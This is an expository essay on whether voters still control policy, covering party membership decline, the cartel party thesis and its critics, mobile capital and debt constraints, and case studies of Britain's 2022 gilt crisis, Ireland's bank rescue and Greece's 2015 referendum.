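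The reviewer also points out that it is hard to measure how politicised a society is, and that Jäger neglects Donald Trump's second term, which has changed policy far more than his first. Jäger himself told Steinmetz-Jenkins that Die Linke's new members are evidence against his thesis.

Poland shows that voters can remove a government without mass parties. Van Biezen and colleagues put the country's party membership ratio at just under 1 per cent in 2009, and Jäger says it is still below 1 per cent. Yet in the 2023 election, which had a record turnout, the governing Law and Justice party lost its majority, and it soon left office. Voters may need mass parties more between elections, when someone has to notice that a minister has dropped a promise and challenge the minister over it.

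### Why unequal turnout matters more than low turnout

Average turnout is a poor measure of popular control unless one also knows who stays at home. Suppose that half of an electorate is poor and half is rich, and that all of the poor and a tenth of the rich, 55 per cent of the electorate, want a new housing programme. If 67 per cent of each half votes, supporters are also 55 per cent of voters, and they win. If turnout among the rich then rises to 87 per cent and nobody changes their mind, average turnout rises to 77 per cent, but supporters fall to 49 per cent of voters. They lose, although they are still a majority of the electorate.

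When turnout is low, poorer people usually abstain more than others, and in European democracies turnout has fallen most among the less educated. Kostelka and Blais plausibly attribute this to a weaker sense of duty. Educated people tend to be interested in politics and vote anyway, while many others used to vote because they felt they ought to, and had less reason to vote as that feeling faded. Even if the decline in voting began as a harmless change in social norms, it can shift control toward people who already have more influence. Parties that know who votes also have little reason to write programmes for those who don't. How far policy follows the preferences of the better-off is disputed.

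Party membership and protest do not close the gap in participation. Party members are on average older, richer and better educated than other citizens, and more of them are men. Kostelka and Blais note that protesters are also more likely to vote, and that people who abstain typically do not protest. A wave of demonstrations can therefore make a country much more political without bringing back the people who had dropped out.

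## How parties came to depend on the state

A party that loses members also loses their subscriptions and their unpaid work at election time. Western Europe's large parties lost members for decades, yet most of them kept their offices, their staff and their expensive campaigns. Katz and Mair argued in 1995 that they did so by turning to the state for money, largely on their own terms because they wrote the laws. The idea of party cartels is now one of the most common axioms in the comparative study of parties, according to Martin and Krouwel (2026) in *From cartel to crusade*, but the evidence for it is weaker than that status suggests.

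### What parties have lived on

Katz and Mair distinguished four types of party. The earliest, in the nineteenth century, when few people could vote, was little more than a committee of notables. Its candidates relied on their own standing and connections, and did not answer to any organised body of supporters. They claimed to pursue the national interest, but tended to define it in ways that matched the interests of people like themselves.

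The mass party appeared around 1880 among people who had no wealth and often no vote. It raised its money from many small subscriptions rather than a few large gifts, and ran its own newspapers because the commercial press ignored it. Since the members paid for everything, they claimed the right to instruct their leaders through a party congress. The leaders may often have got their way anyway, as the sociologist Robert Michels argued in 1911, but they still needed the members' money.

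After 1945 both left and right moved towards what the political scientist Otto Kirchheimer called the catch-all party. Conservative parties had never wanted to represent a single class, because a party of only farmers or industrialists would always be outvoted. Socialist parties had won much of what they had fought for, and the welfare state now provided services they had once organised for their own supporters. Television let leaders speak to everybody at once. Members of catch-all parties became "cheerleaders", in Katz and Mair's word, while the parties took money from many sources and answered mainly to the electorate at large, which judged them on their record.

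Katz and Mair date the cartel party from about 1970 and describe it as an agent of the state. It relies increasingly on public money and hires professionals to run its campaigns. Its members may have more formal rights than before, such as a postal vote for the leader, but people who vote separately at home find it harder to organise a revolt than delegates who meet in a hall.

*The cartel party, consensus democracy and democracy without politics* (Katz, 2016) describes a chain of delegation that runs backwards. Officials use ministers to defend their department's budget, ministers use the hope of promotion to keep members of parliament loyal, and the party recruits voters to keep its politicians in office. Katz admits that each of these relationships is an exchange, and that it is often unclear who is working for whom.

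All four types are simplifications, and Katz and Mair expected real parties to mix them.

### Why losing an election became less dangerous

Parties began to depend on the state when their membership did not keep up with growing electorates and more expensive campaigns. Parties in government could vote themselves subsidies and write the rules on access to radio and television. The subsidies usually depended on past votes or seats, so they favoured existing parties.

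But state money made losing an election more dangerous. A mass party that lost still had its members' subscriptions, while a party that lived on state money could lose its income when it left office. The solution was to fund the losing parties too. Katz and Mair point out that only one policy on a question can prevail at a time, but all the parties can survive together. Ireland and the United Kingdom even paid opposition parties more than governing ones, because the opposition had no civil servants to help it. Parties also shared jobs. The four main Swiss parties divided the seats in the federal government, and Dutch parties divided the appointments of mayors.

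This matters for popular control because fear of losing office is supposed to make politicians listen to voters. If defeat harms them less, they have less reason to change an unpopular policy.

Katz and Mair expected the process to have gone furthest in Austria, Denmark, Germany, Finland, Norway and Sweden, where subsidies were generous and parties were used to cooperating. They expected it to have gone least far in the United Kingdom, where subsidies were small and the parties adversarial. By the early 1990s the British parties were, if anything, moving away from the model. Labour seemed unable to win and had warmed to proportional representation. The Conservatives shared fewer appointments and honours with their opponents, since they seemed unlikely to lose power and so had little reason to make opposition more comfortable.

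The argument implies that parties will rely more on state funding, their policies will become more alike, and new parties will face higher barriers. It also implies that voters who dislike the result will eventually turn against the established parties as a group, since replacing one with another changes little.

### How much public money parties receive

The share of countries giving parties direct subsidies rose from 57 per cent in 2003 to more than 71 per cent by 2022. Parties' dependence on state money varies widely. In Norway and Spain it provides most of their income. German law caps a party's general state funding at the amount the party raises itself, and therefore at half of its income, although parliamentary groups and party foundations receive separate grants. British parties still rely mainly on private money.

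A German dispute shows how the incentives work. In 2018 the governing Christian Democrats and Social Democrats raised the annual ceiling on state funding for parties from €165 million to €190 million. The Greens, the Free Democrats and the Left Party, all in opposition, challenged the increase, and the Constitutional Court struck it down in 2023. By then the Greens and Free Democrats were in government, and they joined the Social Democrats and Christian Democrats in passing a new law that restored most of the increase. The new law gave the justification that the court had found missing, but the two parties' interests had also changed.

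Some countries have gone against the trend by cutting state funding for parties. Canada phased out its per-vote subsidy after 2011, and Italy abolished direct funding between 2014 and 2017.

### Kitschelt's objection

Suppose two parties share 100 million in subsidies each term, in proportion to their votes, and each normally wins half. Both know that voters want cheaper childcare. A quiet campaign costs 10 million. Promising cheaper childcare and campaigning hard on it costs 25 million, but if only one party does this, it wins 70 per cent of the vote. The table shows what each party has left after paying for its campaign, in millions.

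| | B stays quiet | B campaigns hard |
|---|---|---|
| **A stays quiet** | A 40, B 40 | A 20, B 45 |
| **A campaigns hard** | A 45, B 20 | A 25, B 25 |

If B stays quiet, A gets 45 by campaigning hard and 40 by staying quiet. If B campaigns hard, A gets 25 by campaigning hard and 20 by staying quiet. A is therefore better off campaigning hard whatever B does, and the same is true for B. So both campaign hard and get 25 each, although both would prefer the 40 each they would get by staying quiet. This is a prisoner's dilemma. *Citizens, politicians, and party cartellization* (Kitschelt 2000) argues that cooperation between parties produces this problem, which prevents cartels from forming. *A Conditional Pattern of Political Cartelization* (Doroftei 2009) explains that the objection rests on subsidies being tied to seats, which gives a party with few seats a constant reason to stop cooperating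 and adopt more popular policies.

The objection is strong, but it depends on how the state divides the money. If the state paid half in equal shares and only half by votes, and only one party campaigned hard, that party would have 35 million left. That is less than the 40 million it gets by staying quiet, so it would no longer be tempted to campaign hard. The example also leaves out the appeal of holding office, which usually makes campaigning hard more tempting.

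In Canada, a party did something similar with the subsidy itself. The Conservatives raised more from private donors than their rivals, so they could better afford to lose public money. When Stephen Harper's minority government tried to end the subsidy in 2008, the opposition parties united to bring down the government, and he dropped the plan. He succeeded after winning a majority in 2011.

Kitschelt also rejected the claim that party leaders had cut themselves off from voters. He thought they had become more sensitive to what voters wanted, and that their policies had converged for reasons outside party competition. In a later paper he pointed to the decline of clientelism, in which politicians give people jobs and favours in return for votes. Parties that can no longer gain support this way have to win it with policies. That seems right, though a party may give up clientelism without offering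 voters much choice of policy.

### The reply, and the restatement of 2009

Katz and Mair originally argued that parties cooperate partly because professional politicians see their opponents as colleagues who also want job security and with whom they will have to work for years. Doroftei finds this unconvincing, because long acquaintance can produce conflict as easily as cooperation.

A better answer is that elections repeat. In the example, a party that breaks ranks gains 5 million once. If its rival then campaigns hard at every later election, it loses 15 million each time. As long as no election is known to be the last, staying quiet is the better choice for any leader who values each term's money at more than a quarter of the previous term's. Blyth (2003), in *Globalization and the Limits of Democratic Choice*, makes a similar argument from business. After a price war, firms learn to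 avoid another, so when one raises its price, the others follow without any agreement. But party leaders often lose their jobs after a single defeat, so they may not be that patient.

Blyth also argued that parties can remove the temptation to break ranks. If they hand a policy to a central bank or an international body, none of them can credibly promise to change it, which works like a binding quota in a business cartel. He and Katz developed this into a fuller reply to Kitschelt in 2005. They argued that slower growth and strained budgets had made it harder to win votes by promising ever more public services, so a party that broke ranks had little to gain.

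Doroftei accepts only part of this reply. Parties that cannot compete over the budget can still fight over religion, nationality or immigration, so a narrow economic debate produces a cartel only where those questions matter little. He also thinks leaders must control their parties firmly enough to keep any bargain they make. He thinks Romania met both conditions. After its 2008 election, the two main rivals, one on the left and one on the centre-right, formed a government together.

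The Dutch political scientist Ruud Koole had raised a different problem in 1996. A cartel is a relationship between several parties, so he thought it made no sense to call a single party a cartel party. Katz and Mair had partly conceded this in their first article, writing that it was perhaps more accurate to speak of cartel parties in the plural. *The Cartel Party Thesis* (Katz and Mair 2009) separated the argument into its components and clarified what they meant by collusion. A few large parties could collude without a secret deal if they watched one another and restrained themselves. The restatement also gave more weight to the limits on what governments could promise.

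These changes made the thesis more plausible but also harder to test. The 1995 article identified cartels by large subsidies and cooperation between parties, and it put Britain at the bottom of the list. Blyth looked for parties that had narrowed their economic promises and given decisions away, and Britain became one of his main examples. He notes that the new Labour government gave the Bank of England control of interest rates in 1997 without having put this in its manifesto. A study of British parties could therefore support the thesis or count against it, depending on which measure it used.

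### What the tests found

In *Cartel Parties in Western Europe?*, Detterbeck (2005) compared parties in Denmark, Germany, Switzerland and the United Kingdom, examining who held power inside them, how far they relied on the state, and whether they shared privileges while keeping newcomers out. He found party cartels in Denmark and Germany, though they had developed differently. In Britain the large parties could not agree on the rules of political competition, and the Conservatives in government had damaged vital interests of their opponents. The Swiss parties largely agreed about state funding, but they could not settle it among themselves because voters could call a referendum on the law. In 1992 voters rejected a reform that would have given members of parliament better support.

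His German evidence also shows that a shortage of members cannot have been the original reason for subsidies. Parliament began subsidising parties in 1959 and expanded the payments in the 1960s, while party membership was growing rapidly. Ingrid van Biezen and Petr Kopecký later found that places with higher subsidies also tended to have higher party membership, which counts against the idea that public money drives members away.

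Detterbeck found that office-holders dominated most parties' national executives, as Katz and Mair expected. They also expected national and regional politicians to leave each other alone, but he found the two groups sitting on the same party bodies. Differences between individual parties mattered more than any common trend. Katz and Mair thought Denmark was among the countries most likely to fit their model, but research at the time found that its parties fitted it only in part (Kosiara-Pedersen 2024).

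The prediction that subsidies keep out new parties has little support. Scarrow (2006), in *Party subsidies and the freezing of party competition*, compared how subsidies and party systems had developed in European democracies. She found little evidence that subsidies kept new parties out, and some signs that certain schemes increased the number of parties. A new party that qualifies for a subsidy can use it to hire staff and survive a bad election, and this help may matter more to it than to a rich, established party.

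Later statistical work mostly supports this. Potter and Tavits (2015), in *The impact of campaign finance laws on party competition*, found more parties where the rules gave them more equal access to money. Rashkova and Su (2020), in *Political finance regimes and party system size*, studied subsidies and limits on donations and spending in 43 European democracies. More equal conditions were associated with larger party systems in new democracies than in established ones. Money may make less difference in older democracies because of voters' loyalties and the established parties' organisations.

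Other rules can keep parties out. Rashkova (2010), in *Political Learning, Legal Constraints and Party System Development*, found fewer parties where they had to pay deposits or collect signatures before an election, but no significant effect of public funding. Established parties that wanted to protect themselves would therefore do better to raise deposits than subsidies.

These studies count parties, so they don't settle the question that matters most for post-democracy, which is whether the parties offer the same policies. A parliament with two parties may give voters more choice about the budget than one with ten.

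Even where parties do agree, it may be hard to tell a cartel from legitimate cooperation. The political scientist Arend Lijphart praised "consensus democracies", in which parties share power, compromise and leave some decisions to independent institutions. Katz noticed a "striking similarity" between that model and his description of cartels. He thinks consensus democracy gives voters less control, but leaves open whether it governs better. The Swiss practice of sharing government seats can therefore be seen as a success or as a sign of a cartel, depending on whether one values agreement or the power to vote a government out.

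### New parties since 2010

New parties' successes since 2010 seem to count against the theory that established parties protect themselves from competition. Italy's Five Star Movement won about a quarter of the vote at its first general election, in 2013. Podemos entered the Spanish parliament in 2015 as its third-largest party, and Emmanuel Macron's new party won a majority in France in 2017. Germany's AfD, founded in 2013, came second in the 2025 election.

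Katz and Mair had already written in 1995 that a cartel could not prevent challenges from outside, and that attempts to exclude newcomers might give the newcomers "a weapon with which to mobilize the support of the disaffected". They saw parties such as the National Front in France and the Freedom Party in Austria gaining from a promise to break up "cosy" arrangements. The childcare example shows why such a promise can work. If a third party takes up the neglected policy and wins 30 per cent, each of the two old parties falls to 35 per cent and has 25 million left after a quiet campaign, the same amount that open competition would have left it.

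Sweden offers an unusually clear case of established parties trying to limit competition. In December 2014, after the anti-immigration Sweden Democrats had helped to defeat the government's budget, six other parties agreed that the weaker of the two main blocs would in future let the stronger one pass its budget. The agreement was meant to last until 2022 but collapsed in October 2015, when the Christian Democrats, one of the smallest parties involved, withdrew. The parties had acted more openly than the thesis requires, and their agreement failed much as Kitschelt would have predicted.

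The success of new parties therefore refutes a strong version of the thesis, in which the old parties can keep new ones out. It only weakly supports the version Katz and Mair defended, because that version can attribute newcomers' failure to the barriers and their success to a voter rebellion against the cartel. A stricter prediction would be that challengers do best where parties depend most on the state and cooperate most closely. Challengers have done well in Austria and Sweden, but also in Britain, which is at the opposite end of Katz and Mair's list.

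Voters may also be angry about something simpler than party funding. Schou (2025), in *Political parties and democracy*, a draft report for the Council of Europe's parliamentary assembly, links anti-establishment movements to a loss of trust in parties that seem unresponsive, elitist or corrupt. Parties can seem this way with or without subsidies. If the old parties change their policies when a newcomer takes their votes, as Kitschelt expected, voters still have some effective control, although they have to stop voting for a party to use it.

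Italy's established parties agreed to phase out public subsidies for parties after the Five Star Movement attacked the subsidies and refused its own share of public campaign funds. Donations from ordinary citizens did not replace the lost money. Most of the remaining private funding came from members of parliament, mayors and other politicians, many of whom were paying their parties out of public salaries.

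## How mobile capital and past commitments limit what voters can choose

Blyth and Katz argued that parties promise less than they once did partly because budgets are strained. If this is right, competition between parties can't give voters much control over economic policy, because some of the limits lie outside party politics. Investors can move their money elsewhere, and governments inherit treaties, debts and programmes from their predecessors.

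### Why governments court investors who ask for nothing

The American political scientist Charles Lindblom gave the classic account of how investors limit governments in *Politics and Markets* (1977). In a market economy, private firms decide where to build factories and how many people to employ. Voters punish a government for unemployment, but it cannot order firms to invest and can only make investing attractive. Ministers therefore care about what business wants even when no business has asked them for anything. Political scientists call this the structural power of business, to distinguish it from the influence firms gain by lobbying.

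Firms can put pressure on a government without intending to. If a new rule lowers profits, each firm may postpone a project for its own reasons, and unemployment then rises as it would if the firms had agreed to punish the government. A minister who expects this may drop the rule before announcing it, so firms can influence policy without leaving any visible evidence.

In *Structural Dependence of the State on Capital*, Przeworski and Wallerstein (1988) concluded from a formal model that, with the right taxes and transfers, almost any division of consumption between workers and owners is compatible with continued investment. They noted that both Marxists and free-market economists believed every government under capitalism must protect the owners of wealth, and the model showed this to be false for policies already in place.

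A simplified example shows why. Suppose the owner of a firm has made a profit of 100 and can either spend it now or invest it and have 110 to spend next year. The government taxes only the profits that owners spend.

| Tax on profits that owners spend | Spend now | Invest, then spend next year |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 110 |
| 50% in both years | 50 | 55 |
| None this year, 50% from next year | 100 | 55 |

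A 50 per cent tax in both years leaves the owner poorer but doesn't change the reward for investing, because waiting still brings 10 per cent more. But if the owner expects the tax to start next year, investing leaves 55 to spend and not investing leaves 100. Similarly, in Przeworski and Wallerstein's model, policies that redistribute income without reducing investment once they are in force do reduce it while people are waiting for them.

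This is a problem for democracy, because parties are supposed to announce their plans before an election and debate them afterwards. A government that did so would see investment fall first, and might drop the tax before it had a chance to work. A surprise tax would solve this problem, but voters would have no say in it. The example also assumes that owners can't avoid the tax by moving abroad or spending their money there, which is less realistic when capital moves more freely.

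Something like this happened in France in the early 1980s. The Socialist François Mitterrand won the presidency in May 1981 with plans to nationalise banks and large firms and raise public spending, and money began leaving the country before he took office. France devalued its currency three times in two years. In March 1983 the government chose austerity over leaving the European exchange-rate system. Fear of the programme only partly explains this. France was also expanding its economy while its trading partners were in recession, which increased its imports.

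### Rodrik's trilemma and Streeck's two constituencies

Mitterrand could have kept his programme by leaving the exchange-rate system. The economist Dani Rodrik generalised this kind of choice in *The Globalization Paradox* (2011). He argued that a country can have at most two of the following three in full: deep economic integration, national sovereignty and democratic politics. Deep integration means that borders add almost nothing to the cost of trade or investment, which requires countries to have much the same rules. If national governments adopt whatever rules traders and investors need, their voters lose the power to choose different ones. Democratic institutions above the nation state could set common rules, but then states would lose sovereignty. Or countries could keep sovereignty and democracy and accept some barriers, as they did after the Second World War, when most of them restricted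 capital movements.

One of Rodrik's examples is Argentina, which tied its peso to the dollar in 1991 to win investors' trust. Ten years later the government was cutting public wages and pensions to keep paying its foreign creditors. After riots in December 2001 the president resigned, and the country defaulted and gave up the dollar link. Argentina had put integration first for a decade, but its politicians could not get the public to accept the cuts.

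The trilemma is nearly true by definition at the extremes, since identical rules everywhere leave national voters nothing to decide. Real countries have some of all three, and the trilemma can't show how much democracy they lose by signing one more trade agreement. Voters may also want the rules that the agreement requires.

In *Buying Time*, published in German in 2013, Wolfgang Streeck argued that since the 1970s governments have borrowed to cover the gap between what citizens expect from the state and what it can raise in taxes. Borrowing gave the state a second constituency, its creditors. Citizens belong to one country, where they have rights and vote every few years, while creditors have contracts, can live anywhere and can sell their bonds on any working day. Creditors want assurance that the state will pay them first if money runs short. A government that has to borrow again next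 month has good reason to reassure them, even if this disappoints its voters.

The two groups overlap more than this suggests, because many citizens own government bonds through their pensions. We can also infer little from the size of the debt alone. Japan's government owes more than twice what the country produces in a year, yet for decades it paid some of the lowest interest rates in the world. It borrows in its own currency, mostly from Japanese lenders, and its central bank has bought a large part of the debt.

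### What happened to company taxes and welfare states

If governments compete for investment, we would expect corporate tax rates to fall, and average rates have fallen. The average among members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies, fell from 32.3 per cent in 2000 to 24.1 per cent in 2025. In the wider set of countries covered by the OECD's *Corporate Tax Statistics 2025* (2025), it fell from 28.0 per cent in 2000 to 21.7 per cent in 2019 and has changed little since.

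Revenue has not fallen along with tax rates. According to the OECD's *Corporate tax revenues remain elevated while tax rates stabilise* (2026), company taxes raised 3.6 per cent of GDP in the average high-income country in 2023. In low-income countries they rose from 0.8 per cent of GDP in 2000 to 3.1 per cent. Governments often removed deductions when they cut rates, profits grew, and more people ran their businesses as companies.

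Mobile capital has therefore not stopped governments from taxing profits. But steady revenue doesn't prove that governments were free to choose, because voters might have wanted them to take a larger share of growing profits. Combining lower rates with fewer deductions can also shift the tax burden from firms that can easily move to firms that can't.

Governments have tried to regain some control by acting together, a small version of Rodrik's option of common rules. In 2021 more than 130 of them agreed that large multinationals should pay at least 15 per cent tax. Tax rates had mostly stopped falling by then, so the agreement cannot have caused this. In 2025 the G7 countries agreed to exempt companies with American parents from its main provisions.

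Large welfare states have survived as well. Public social spending in the average OECD country rose from roughly 17 per cent of GDP in 1990 to about 21 per cent in the early 2020s, and Denmark and Sweden have very open economies and some of the highest taxes in the world. Rodrik himself found in 1998 that more open economies tend to have larger governments, perhaps because people exposed to shocks from abroad want more insurance. Spending is an imperfect measure because it rises with the number of pensioners even if each gets less, but this evidence still does not fit a simple race to the bottom.

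Part of the explanation is that past commitments also constrain governments that want to cut spending. The American political scientist Paul Pierson argued in the 1990s that welfare programmes create millions of recipients who will defend them. Inherited programmes can thus stop a government from removing something voters want.

Bond investors may also care less about such programmes than people suppose. For *Global Capital and National Governments* (2003), the political scientist Layna Mosley asked fund managers what they looked at. In rich democracies they watched inflation and the overall deficit, and paid little attention to what the money was spent on. A government could therefore run a generous welfare state as long as it raised the taxes to pay for it. In poorer countries, where default seemed more likely, investors examined the details too. This suggests that voters have less choice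 when investors begin to doubt that a country will repay its debt. Those doubts often arise during a crisis, when voters most want a change of policy.

### The British bond market in 2022

Britain seemed to provide an example of investors' power in autumn 2022. Liz Truss had just become prime minister after winning a vote of Conservative party members. On 23 September her chancellor, Kwasi Kwarteng, announced about £45 billion of tax cuts, which he planned to fund by borrowing. He presented them without an independent forecast. Interest rates on British government bonds (gilts) rose by more than a percentage point in four days. The Bank of England said this was three times larger than any previous move, according to BBC News' *Risk of £50bn bond sale sparked emergency Bank of England move*.

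Ten days after the announcement, Kwarteng dropped his plan to abolish the 45 per cent top rate of income tax. Civil Service World's *Bank of England chief calls mini-budget fallout ‘unprecedented’* called this a "screaming U-turn". Kwarteng lost his job on 14 October, his successor reversed nearly all the other cuts, and Truss announced her resignation on 20 October.

However, the rise in interest rates only partly reflected investors' judgement of the tax cuts. *What caused the LDI crisis?* (Pinter, Siriwardane and Walker, 2024), a post on the Bank of England's staff blog, estimated that forced sales by funds working for pension schemes caused about half of the fall in gilt prices. The tax plans probably caused the rest.

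These liability-driven investment (LDI) funds buy gilts partly with borrowed money. In the economists' example, a pension scheme with £100 puts £30 into a fund, which borrows £120 and buys £150 of gilts. If gilts lose a fifth of their value, the fund's holding is worth £120, the same as its debt, and its lenders want more security. The pension scheme still has £70, but its trustees may need time to approve a transfer, so the fund may have to sell gilts. Such sales push prices down further and put other funds in the same position.

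To separate this effect from that of the tax cuts, Pinter and colleagues' working paper *Fire sales of safe assets* (2024) compared gilts that LDI funds held in different amounts but that matured at similar times, and so should have reacted similarly to the government's plans. At the worst point, the selling had lowered the prices of the gilts that the funds held most heavily by about 7 per cent. The true effect may be larger, because the comparison leaves out any fall in price that the selling caused across all gilts. Hedge funds also seem to have waited to buy until prices had nearly reached the bottom.

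Cunliffe (2022), then a deputy governor of the Bank, wrote that fund managers' warnings implied the funds could sell at least another £50 billion of gilts in a short time. On 28 September the Bank offered to buy up to £65 billion of gilts. It bought less than a third of that and, according to the Bank of England's *Financial stability buy/sell tools*, had sold them all by January 2023.

The episode fits Lindblom's theory well, since the pension funds sold because they needed cash, not to punish the government. It fits Streeck's less well, because many of the forced sellers managed British workers' retirement savings, and the policy they helped defeat was a tax cut for companies and high earners.

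It is also not clear that the public lost control of policy, although ministers did. Truss had not won a general election, and her plans went well beyond the manifesto on which her party had won the last one. Polls found that most people opposed abolishing the top rate, and many voters got an outcome they preferred.

### Mair on responsive and responsible government

Peter Mair focused more on what such limits do to parties. Flinders (2017) explains in *Fifty years of representative and responsible government* that Mair built on a 1964 book by the political scientist A. H. Birch, who thought that British government had to be both representative and responsible and relied on disciplined parties to balance these demands. Mair (2009) argued in *Representative versus responsible government* that the two demands were becoming incompatible. Responsive government follows public opinion, while responsible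 government honours existing commitments and constraints and considers long-term consequences.

According to Mair, governments' past commitments had become heavier. Members of the euro, for example, gave up control of their interest rates and exchange rates and accepted limits on their deficits. Even a government without such treaties inherits most of its budget. The American economist Eugene Steuerle calculated the share of federal revenue left after paying interest and funding programmes that continue without a new vote, such as public pensions. It was well over half in the early 1960s, but fell below zero in 2009, during a deep recession. Congress kept formal control of the money, since it could still change those programmes by an ordinary law, but doing so is difficult because most voters want to keep them.

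Mair also thought that public opinion had become harder to read, because parties had lost the unions and churches that once told them what their supporters wanted. He thought parties could no longer persuade people to accept a broken promise either. A member of a mass party might have trusted its leaders when they said they had no choice, but a voter with no loyalty to the party has little reason to. Andeweg points out that this is the only role cartel parties have in Mair's later argument.

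Streeck reviewed Mair's book in New Left Review and thought it left open the important question of why parties had turned to responsible government. They might have had no alternative, they might have found sharing power comfortable, or their supporters might already have deserted them. He also thought that the pressure to protect profits from voters was much older than globalisation, and that fast postwar growth had only hidden it for a time. The political theorist Henrik Enroth, whose criticism Flinders discusses, objects that parties have never stopped representing people. They still have to claim to speak for voters, who can reject the claim.

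### Ireland from the bank guarantee to the 2011 election

In *Bini Smaghi vs. the Parties*, Mair (2011) used the financial crisis in Ireland, his own country, as his main case to show how far the two kinds of government had diverged. The title refers to Lorenzo Bini Smaghi, an Italian economist on the board of the European Central Bank (ECB), which runs monetary policy for the euro area.

Irish banks had grown enormously during a property boom. In late September 2008, two weeks after the American bank Lehman Brothers failed, the Irish government guaranteed almost all of its banks' debts for two years. Eichengreen (2015), in *The Irish Crisis and the EU from a Distance*, writes that the government apparently did not consult European officials, who learned of the decision only hours before the public. The government could have protected depositors and made existing bondholders take losses,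 or guaranteed every bank except the two worst. But it believed the managers of Anglo Irish Bank, who said their bank was only short of cash when it was in fact insolvent.

The banks' losses were many times larger than the early estimates. In September 2010 the finance minister, Brian Lenihan, put the cost of the rescue at €50 billion. Private lenders were pulling out, and the banks relied increasingly on loans from the ECB and emergency loans from Ireland's central bank. The ECB could block the emergency loans. In November Ireland applied for help from the EU and the International Monetary Fund (IMF), and received €67.5 billion in loans on condition that it cut its deficit. Officials from the EU, the IMF and the ECB, known together as the troika, reviewed its progress every quarter.

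People disagree about who forced the decision. Two months later, Bini Smaghi told Beesley in *Ireland's meltdown is the outcome of the policies of its elected politicians* that the claim that the ECB had pushed the government into the rescue was "totally wrong", and that if anybody had forced it, the markets had. But Eichengreen notes that letters the ECB released in 2014 confirm that its president, Jean-Claude Trichet, had threatened to end the emergency loans.

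A clearer conflict followed over €19 billion that the banks owed to senior bondholders whom the guarantee did not cover. The IMF wanted to cut these debts by about half, and the Irish government fully supported this. The ECB feared that lenders would then stop funding banks elsewhere in the euro area. It opposed the cut, and the bondholders got their money.

Ireland held a general election on 25 February 2011. Fianna Fáil, which had led the government since 1997, fell from 78 seats to 20. Fine Gael and Labour won 113 of the 166 seats, the largest majority in the country's history according to Bruegel, a think tank in Brussels. Both parties had promised to renegotiate the rescue and make senior bondholders take losses. Labour's leader had told voters that they could have "Frankfurt's way or Labour's way", referring to the ECB, which is based in Frankfurt.

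Before the election, Bini Smaghi had warned that it would be "dramatic" if a new government broke Ireland's promises. The new finance minister, Michael Noonan, tried to impose the losses but gave up. He later told a parliamentary inquiry that Trichet had warned him a bomb would go off in Dublin if he went ahead. The regional newspaper The Munster Express concluded that the government had very few options short of leaving the euro.

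The new government got better terms. The euro countries reduced the interest rate on their loans in 2011 as part of a wider deal. In 2013 Ireland replaced its promise to pay about €3.1 billion a year for the failed banks with bonds that would fall due in 27 to 40 years, which reduced the real cost by roughly a third. The election and the negotiations after it affected how fast taxpayers would pay and how much. But they did not make senior bondholders share the cost, which both the old and new governments had wanted.

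Ireland is weaker evidence for Mair on austerity. Eichengreen writes that the Irish authorities were fully committed to cutting the deficit quickly, and that the troika may even have slowed them down. It gave them an extra year to reach their target. When a government and its lenders agree, the outcome doesn't show which of them was in charge.

Mair also used the case to question the usual account of the chain of delegation, because Irish ministers had to satisfy the troika as well as parliament. Labour could not persuade its supporters to accept this, and at the next election, in 2016, it kept only seven of its 37 seats.

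### Greece's referendum of 2015

The Greek left-wing party Syriza won the election of January 2015 by promising to end austerity, but five months of negotiations with the country's lenders brought no agreement. The prime minister, Alexis Tsipras, called a referendum on the lenders' latest proposals and campaigned for a No. The ECB then refused to increase its emergency lending, and the government closed the banks and limited withdrawals to €60 a day. On 5 July, 61 per cent of voters rejected the proposals. Barely a week later, as Andeweg recalls, Tsipras accepted an even harsher programme.

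Voters were overruled, but polls also showed that a large majority of Greeks wanted to keep the euro. The referendum did not offer a choice between accepting the terms and leaving the euro, and Tsipras decided that refusing the terms would mean leaving. He called a new election for September and won it with nearly the same share of the vote as in January, but turnout fell from about 64 to 57 per cent. The result could mean that voters forgave him or that they had resigned themselves to the terms.

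Voters in the lending countries, as well as bondholders, limited what Greek voters could choose. Most of the money lent to Greece came from other euro countries, some of them poorer than Greece. In 2011 Slovakia's government lost a vote of confidence over its contribution to the rescue fund. The political scientists Degner and Leuffen studied how Germany formed its position on reforms such as that fund, and argue that the government followed what German citizens wanted because it was worried about votes and the public was paying close attention. On this view, creditor governments that followed their own voters left voters in debtor countries with less to decide.

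### Did governments stop responding to voters?

In *Does fiscal pressure constrain policy responsiveness?*, Elsässer and Haffert (2021) compared German policy with public opinion, using polls on about 450 tax and spending proposals between 1980 and 2016. Policy followed opinion less closely when public finances were under more pressure, whether the government was left-wing or right-wing. This supports Mair's view that tight budgets weaken responsiveness. But budget pressure rises and falls, so the finding does not imply a permanent loss of responsiveness.

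Research on the euro crisis supports a similar conclusion. In *The European Decade of Crises*, a blog post for the Journal of Common Market Studies, Johannes Karremans compares how governments in France, Germany and Spain framed and shaped their budgets. Long-term stability was their main concern only from 2010 to 2014. They then returned to spending increases and tax cuts for domestic groups, although France and Spain were still over the EU's deficit limit. *Political alternatives under European economic governance* examined German budget speeches from 2009 to 2019 and found that changes in the governing coalition still affected the government's priorities.

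These results count against Mair's prediction that the gap would keep growing. But they come from fairly strong economies. Germany was the euro area's main creditor, and Spain borrowed from the rescue fund only to repair its banks. None of the three went through a full programme like those of Ireland or Greece, where lenders had to approve the budget. In the countries that did, satisfaction with democracy fell further behind the rest of the euro area after the first Greek rescue in 2010. Governments may regain their freedom to set policy before citizens believe again that voting matters.

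### Who chose the constraints

Bini Smaghi's defence was that the Irish had chosen their situation. For years they had elected governments that kept taxes low and let the banks grow, and they had enjoyed the results. "Democracies have to be accountable and consistent with their own choices," he told Beesley. The Elcano Royal Institute's *Crisis and Change in Ireland* also calls the crisis home-made. In a 1992 referendum, the Irish had also approved the treaty that created the euro. Eichengreen notes that Iceland built an even more oversized banking system without the euro.

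This is a fair answer to anyone who thinks foreigners imposed the whole crisis, but voters can only choose risks they know about. Eichengreen recounts that the IMF warned in 2007 that lending was growing fast, that much of it went to builders and property firms, and that the banks relied heavily on borrowing from financial markets. But it still concluded that the banks were sound. Ireland's own regulators also noticed some of the problems but did little about them. A voter who followed the official assessments would have been more reassured than alarmed. No party had campaigned on guaranteeing the banks' debts, and ministers decided to do it in a single night.

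Responsible government can also protect people who have no vote yet. A government that borrows to please today's voters leaves the bill to later ones, and Bini Smaghi argued that the poorest suffer most when a country defaults. These are serious reasons to honour debts in general, but they don't settle which debts to honour. Irish taxpayers, for example, had not borrowed the money that banks owed their senior bondholders. The relief Ireland won in 2013 came partly from postponing payments for decades, so people who were children during the crisis will make some of those payments.

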